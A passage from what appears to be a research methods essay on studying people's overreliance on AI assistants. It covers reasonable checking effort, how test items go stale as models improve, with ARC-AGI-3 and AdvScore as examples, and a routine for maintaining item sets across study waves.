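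Learning is also a separate outcome. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied whether people who use AI for unfamiliar programming tasks learn less from them. According to Anthropic's summary, participants with AI finished only about two minutes faster and averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. A low quiz score does not show that someone accepted a mistake, because people can learn little even from an assistant that is always right. But the largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. If that gap lasts, people who learn with AI may be worse at catching its errors later. A reliance study could test this by giving both groups code with the same seeded defects a few weeks afterwards.

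### When an agent delivers a whole feature

An agent can now write a whole feature, test it and report back. The reviewer typically sees a short summary of hundreds of lines of code and a list of passing tests. The agent may have misunderstood a requirement without any line of the code looking wrong.

Suppose the hotel asks for a report of bookings "until 31 March" and its written policy says that this includes the 31st. The agent assumes that the 31st is excluded and writes the code and 24 tests on that basis. All 24 pass because the code and the tests contain the same mistake. A reviewer won't find the error by rerunning the tests, but will find it by comparing them with the policy, because one test checks that the report leaves out the 31st.

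Mutation testing can't produce an item like this, because it changes the code but not the requirement. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) includes some good examples. In one of its seeded defects, the code schedules an aircraft for maintenance only when it has reached its limits for both flight hours and flights, but the rule requires maintenance at either limit. The code looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know the rule. The reviewers in that experiment were AI models, and their detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the rule was. Such an item is fair to human reviewers only if they know the rule from their work or can find it in the materials.

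Features are also harder to score. A reviewer may send the work back and receive a new version with different faults, and a large feature may contain natural errors that the researchers never noticed. Giving every reviewer the same recorded delivery, with identical files, summary and test results, would help, as would writing separate hidden tests for each requirement.

### How much checking is reasonable?

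Checking everything would defeat the purpose of using an agent. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, in which 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, but 11 wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones. A participant who skips a check may have reasonably decided that it was not worth the time.

A check is worth making if:

chance of a defect × chance that the check finds it × cost of missing it > cost of the check

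Suppose a check takes five minutes and finds half of all hidden defects. If 4% of an agent's deliveries contain one, the programmer makes 50 checks, or about four hours' work, for each defect found. That is too much work for a script that somebody will use once, but well worth doing for software that handles payments. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, a third of the tasks had a hidden defect, so the same check would have found one every 30 minutes. A programmer who checked only as often as makes sense in everyday work would therefore have looked careless in the study.

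It seems reasonable to expect programmers to test each requirement in the brief, including its limits, but not to read every line of code. The date-range function is a fair item because testing the last day takes a minute. Asking the assistant for a security review takes even less effort. When Mousavi and colleagues did this after their experiment, Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases in which the code allowed an outdated encryption standard. Only two of their 44 developers had deliberately raised security with Copilot, although all of them knew that the researchers would assess security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes coding sessions in which none of 14 developers mentioned security in their first prompts.

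Researchers should decide how much checking to expect of participants before they collect any data. They could show the brief and the visible tests to a few experienced programmers who don't know about the defect, and ask which checks they would expect of a colleague. If none of those checks would reveal the defect, participants who miss it have done nothing wrong, and the item is too hard.

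## How items go out of date and what to do about it

An item chosen because a model gets it wrong stops producing a natural error once a newer model gets it right. The researchers may not notice, because the assistant still answers fluently and participants still mostly accept the answer. The only sign may be that participants score fairly high.

Suppose 75% of people solve an item alone, 45% solve it after wrong advice and 80% after right advice. For the first half of a study, the live model fails the item 80% of the time. Then the provider updates the model and the failure rate drops to 10%. Average accuracy over the whole study is 64%. A researcher who assumes that everyone saw wrong advice will report that it lowered accuracy by 11 points, when the true drop was 30. Saving every reply that participants receive prevents this mistake, but the study will still have fewer wrong replies than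 planned.

### Better models, leaked answers and new tools

A model may start solving an item because it has become better at that kind of problem, because its training data or a web page it retrieved contained the answer, or because it has gained a tool such as web search. If the answer has leaked, researchers can replace the item with a similar new one, but a model that has become better at that kind of problem can probably solve the new one too.

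Two quick checks help to show whether a new model passes an item because of its tools, a memorised answer or real improvement. The first is to run the model without its tools. If it then fails, the tools made the difference. The second is to change a detail that reverses the right answer. In the brand trap, a one-off order accounted for 28 of Brand A's rise in sales, so Brand B was the right choice. If the order were only 3, Brand A's underlying growth would be 27% and Brand A would be the right choice. A model that has memorised the published answer will still recommend Brand B. One that solves both versions without tools has probably improved, though it may also have trained on many similar items, which these checks can't rule out.

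Publishing a study can leak the answers. The supplement to the film-question study by Marcoccia and colleagues lists the answers to all six questions, including Monica's blue 2008 Toyota Aygo. An assistant that searches the web could find these answers there and no longer fail the questions. Participants can also remember items, and the researchers barred people who had taken part in one experiment from joining a later one.

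### Newer models on the film questions

The same supplement shows how three newer models answered the questions on 9 July 2026. Their replies are below, scored against the published answer key.

| Question | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pirate ship's figurehead** | Sea monster or dragon: correct | Dragon: correct | Varies from book to book: no match |
| **Agatha's hairstyle** | Milkmaid braids: correct | Crown braid: correct | Milkmaid braids: correct |
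| **Team uniform** | Red with white: correct | Red and white: correct | White and red: correct |
| **Monica's vehicle** | Scooter: wrong | No car of her own: wrong | 2016 Toyota Auris: wrong model |
| **Turtle** | Green: correct | Green: correct | Purple shell: wrong |
| **Asenath's pet** | Cat: correct | Cat: correct | Cat: correct |
| **Total** | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Claude's score rises to 4 if its Toyota answer counts, since the key accepts "a Toyota" from a participant. Its reply about the figurehead may also be better than the key's answer, if the design changes between books.

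According to the paper's summary, all three models failed on Monica's vehicle and were often right about the other five questions. This is fair, and even understates their accuracy a little, because 13 of the 15 replies to those five questions match the key. The supplement's heading, which describes several leading models as "hallucinating", makes the results sound worse than the summary does.

If the first experiment had used GPT-5.5 as its live assistant, a participant who copied every reply would have scored 83%, while people with no AI and no payment for accuracy averaged 27.5%. The experiment would have measured mostly whether people accept good advice. The other four experiments did not use a live model, so anyone can repeat them with exactly the same wrong advice.

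The comparison can't show why the newer models did better, because the model, the tools and the prompt all changed at once. ChatGPT and Claude displayed images with some of their answers, and Claude cited an online database of cars in films. Step 3.5 Flash, the model in the experiments, received each question through the survey software with an instruction to answer briefly. With only one reply per question, the comparison also gives little evidence of how often each model fails.

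The Boston Consulting Group case may also be out of date. Its spreadsheet and interviews are unpublished, so outsiders cannot test new models on it. But GPT-4 could already solve it when prompted to think the problem through, and leading models now think problems through without being prompted. The best of them would probably now usually understand the point of the interviews.

### Eight months in the life of ARC-AGI-3

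The fastest recent example of ageing is ARC-AGI-3, a test unrelated to reliance. It is a set of simple games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the foundation behind the test, describes the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed, and 100% means the model matched or beat the human baseline on every level.

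| 2026 | Model | Score on the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| **March** | Best of the models tested at launch | About 0.5% |
| **July** | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| **September** | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| **November** | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| **November** | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The March figure appears in Buntz (2026) in *Research & Development World*, and the July figure in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September score. The last two scores, for models released in November, come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a report on results that the foundation released on 4 December.

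Earlier versions of the test lasted longer. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, describes the first version as a durable test from 2019 to 2024. The second version appeared in March 2025, with puzzles that took people about five minutes each. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a best score of 3.0% two months later, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

A reliance item that people find easy and every leading model gets wrong can still go out of date within months. If a study takes a year from the first draft of its items to publication, models may no longer make many of the natural errors it relied on.

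The scores don't show that all such items will expire this quickly. Companies and prize-seekers worked hard on ARC-AGI-3, whereas nobody is trying to beat an unpublished set of 40 bookkeeping tasks. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize accepts that they don't represent real-world complexity. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This suggests that ordinary work is still a good place to look for confident, well-hidden errors, although a model can fall short of that standard without making one.

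Progress by the best models is also weak evidence about the cheaper models that many people use. On ARC Prize's list, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% on the games and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%, and both date from October 2026. An item that is out of date for one model may still work for another. A researcher who can no longer find items that the best model gets wrong could use a small current model, which avoids most of the drawbacks of bringing back one from 2023.

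A model's setup can affect its score as much as the choice of model. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when ARC Prize used software that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Zeng and colleagues got 95.35% on those games with GPT-5.6 Sol by having it write each game's rules as a program and test them, though they reran the games with low scores and kept the better result.

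OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT. A researcher who screens items on the model directly, without these settings, may therefore collect failures that participants using the ordinary app would never see. The provider could also make an item outdated by changing a setting, without releasing a new model.

### Measuring how far an item has aged

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a score for how well a set of questions still separates people from models. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's skill and each question's difficulty from who got what right. Here the test-takers include both people and models:

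chance of a right answer = σ(γ × (skill − difficulty))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The number γ says how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. AdvScore then combines three quantities for each question:

AdvScore = margin ÷ (1 + disagreement) × (1 + informativeness)

The margin is the chance that a skilled person gets the question right minus the chance that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above the average for their group. Disagreement is the average spread in the most expert people's estimated chances of getting the question right. The integral that defines informativeness in the paper works out to 1 − e^(−γ), so informativeness is higher for questions that distinguish sharply between skill levels. A positive score means people are still ahead. The score of a whole set is the average over its questions.

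| Set of questions | Margin | AdvScore | Change as newer models were added, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AdvQA, trivia by expert writers** | 0.17 | 0.31 | Smallest decline |
| **TrickMe, the Quizbowl questions of Wallace and colleagues** | 0.09 | 0.13 | Highest in 2020, then a sharp fall |
| **FM2, claims to fact-check** | −0.05 | −0.07 | Negative since 2022 |
| **Bamboogle, two-step general knowledge** | −0.12 | −0.21 | Negative since 2022 |

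For AdvQA, disagreement was 0.08 and informativeness 0.93, so the formula gives 0.17 ÷ 1.08 × 1.93, or about 0.30, close to the published 0.31.

A typical Bamboogle question asks for the capital of the second largest US state by area. Once models learned to combine two such facts, the whole set became outdated at once. AdvQA held up better, although its writers worked in spring 2023 against systems much weaker than GPT-4. Sung and colleagues found that questions drawing on common sense and everyday life contributed most to its score. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants ordinary-looking items, but the newest models they compared date from 2024.

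The scores also depend on who took the test, and a different group of people could have produced a different ranking. Online participants and eight teams of trivia experts answered the AdvQA questions. Bamboogle's human answers came only from online workers, one of whom replied "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film.

The penalty for disagreement probably does little to catch ambiguous questions, which is its purpose. Skill hardly helps with an ambiguous question, so γ is close to 0 and the formula gives every expert about the same chance of success. The estimated disagreement is therefore also close to 0. Such questions still score low, but only because their margin is also close to 0.

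For a reliance study with 40 items, the margin alone is enough, and researchers can calculate it without a statistical model. If 75% of people solve an item unaided and the assistant solves it in 20% of runs, the margin is 55 points. If a new version solves it in 90% of runs, the margin falls to −15 points and the item is stale. Neither calculation accounts for how confident the model sounds, a gap that Sung and colleagues acknowledge, or whether the item looks routine.

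### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | What it preserves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **Record the wrong replies** | The exact error, for every later participant | No follow-up questions, and the error slowly becomes historical |
| **Keep an old or weak model** | Live conversation with natural errors | The errors may be cruder than those people now meet |
| **Steer a new model** | Live conversation in a current style | The errors are invented, and participants need an explanation afterwards |
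| **Keep the items private** | Protection against leaked answers | Outsiders cannot inspect the items |
| **Use templates with changing details** | Fresh versions that nobody has published | All versions tend to expire together |
| **Rewrite before each wave** | Natural errors from current models | High cost, which rises as models improve |

Keeping items private can stop people from copying the answers, but it does not stop better programs from solving them. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The winning programs can run offline, so they could not look anything up.

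Templates have a similar weakness. A researcher could write one task about a notice period in working days and generate a hundred versions with different dates and holidays. Memorising one answer won't help a model with the other versions, and a model may still fail some versions while solving most of the others, as happens with the close variants in Humanity's First Exam. But a model that learns to handle working days reliably will solve all hundred. The versions should also count as roughly one item in the analysis, because a person who spots the trick once will spot it again.

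ARC Prize deals with outdated tests by rewriting them. Its second version came more than five years after the first, the third came only a year after the second, and Faisal reports that a fourth is due in early 2027. For reliance items, it is easy to underestimate how many drafts rewriting takes. The earlier estimate was 80 drafts per usable item if the model gets one draft in ten wrong. If it gets one in fifty wrong, the same assumptions give 400 drafts per item, or 16,000 for a set of 40.

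Recording the assistant's replies is the best default because it takes almost no effort on the day researchers find the error and is impossible once the model has changed. A study of how people handle today's assistants also needs new errors, and probably a small group using the live model.

### A maintenance routine

Researchers who run the same set of items more than once could do the following shortly before each wave.

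1. Run every live item 20 times with the model, settings, tools and wordings that participants will use. Keep the item if the model fails at least 14 times and retire it if the model fails 10 times or fewer. If it fails 11 to 13 times, do 20 new runs and keep the item only if at least 14 of those fail.
2. Read the wrong replies again. A new version may still get the item wrong but add a warning, which gives the error away.
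3. Ask new raters whether the item still looks routine, at least once a year. A failure that becomes famous, as miscounted letters did, stops looking routine even if the model still makes the mistake.
4. Include about 15 recorded items that never change from one wave to the next.

Under the rule in the first step, an item that the model still fails 80% of the time has a 99% chance of staying, while one it now fails 50% of the time has about an 8% chance. Testing 40 items takes 800 runs plus a few repeats, which is practical for short questions. For tasks that take an agent an hour, researchers have to use fewer runs and a cruder rule. During the session, repeating a handful of items every day will reveal most sudden updates to the model.

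A retired item can still serve as a right-advice item if the model now fails it at most once in 20 runs. It has already passed the checks on its appearance. Researchers can also add its old wrong reply to the recorded set.

The fourth step includes unchanging recorded items because the surviving live items become less typical with every wave. Suppose people accept 50% of wrong answers in the first wave and 65% in the second, after half the live items have been replaced. People may have become more trusting, or the new errors may be more tempting. If acceptance on the recorded items stayed at 50%, the new errors are the more likely explanation.

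The paper should give the exact model version, the dates of the test runs and the sessions, the tools and settings, the number of runs, each item's failure rate, and how many items the researchers retired. Much of this is routine elsewhere. ARC Prize, for example, publishes the model name, reasoning level and token limits behind its results, and reports different setups separately. With this information, a reader in 2028 can tell whether an acceptance rate describes errors that assistants still make.

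### Do rarer errors matter less?

Overreliance may be becoming less important as natural errors get harder to find, because an assistant that is almost always right does little harm even to someone who never checks it. The opposing view is that people check a reliable assistant less and trust it with more, so the remaining errors are more likely to go unnoticed and do more damage when they do.

An assistant's error rate might fall from 10% to 2% while the share of its errors that users catch falls from half to a tenth.

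undetected errors = error rate × (1 − share detected)

| | Error rate | Share detected | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 10% | 50% | 5% of answers |
| **After** | 2% | 10% | 1.8% of answers |

Errors have fallen by 80%, but undetected errors by only 64%. An experiment with wrong-advice items would correctly find that overreliance had risen from 50% to 90%, even though users were receiving better answers overall.

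The example also shows that inattention alone gives the second view limited support. Even if users stopped checking completely, only 2% of answers would be undetected errors, compared with 5% originally. When people start out catching half of all errors, carelessness can at most double the share of errors they miss, so if the error rate falls by more than half, they will still have fewer undetected errors per answer. Checking less may also be sensible, since each hour of checking now finds far fewer mistakes.

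The total harm can still grow if people use the assistant more or trust it with more important work. With these figures, the number of undetected errors returns to its original level if people ask 2.8 times as many questions. Higher stakes could matter even more. If an undetected error cost £20 to fix when people used the assistant for emails, but costs £200 now that they use it for contracts, the expected cost per 100 answers rises from £100 to £360.

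Averages can also hide tasks on which the assistant has barely improved. Suppose half of a person's tasks are simple and half are messy. The assistant's error rate falls from 10% to 1% on the simple tasks, but only from 30% to 25% on the messy ones. Suppose also that good experiences with the simple tasks make the person stop checking both kinds, so that they catch 10% of errors instead of 50%. Undetected errors then rise from 10% to 11.7% of all answers, even though the assistant has improved on both kinds of task.

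This is the most worrying version of the argument, and it depends on whether people carry their trust from one kind of task to another. Earlier experiments show that people miss more errors when a system makes fewer of them, but mostly within a single task. Vafa and colleagues found that seeing a model answer one question usually did not change how well people expected it to answer another, randomly chosen question, which suggests that trust may not carry over easily between tasks. Their participants saw only one answer at a time, though, and months of good answers at work might have a stronger effect.
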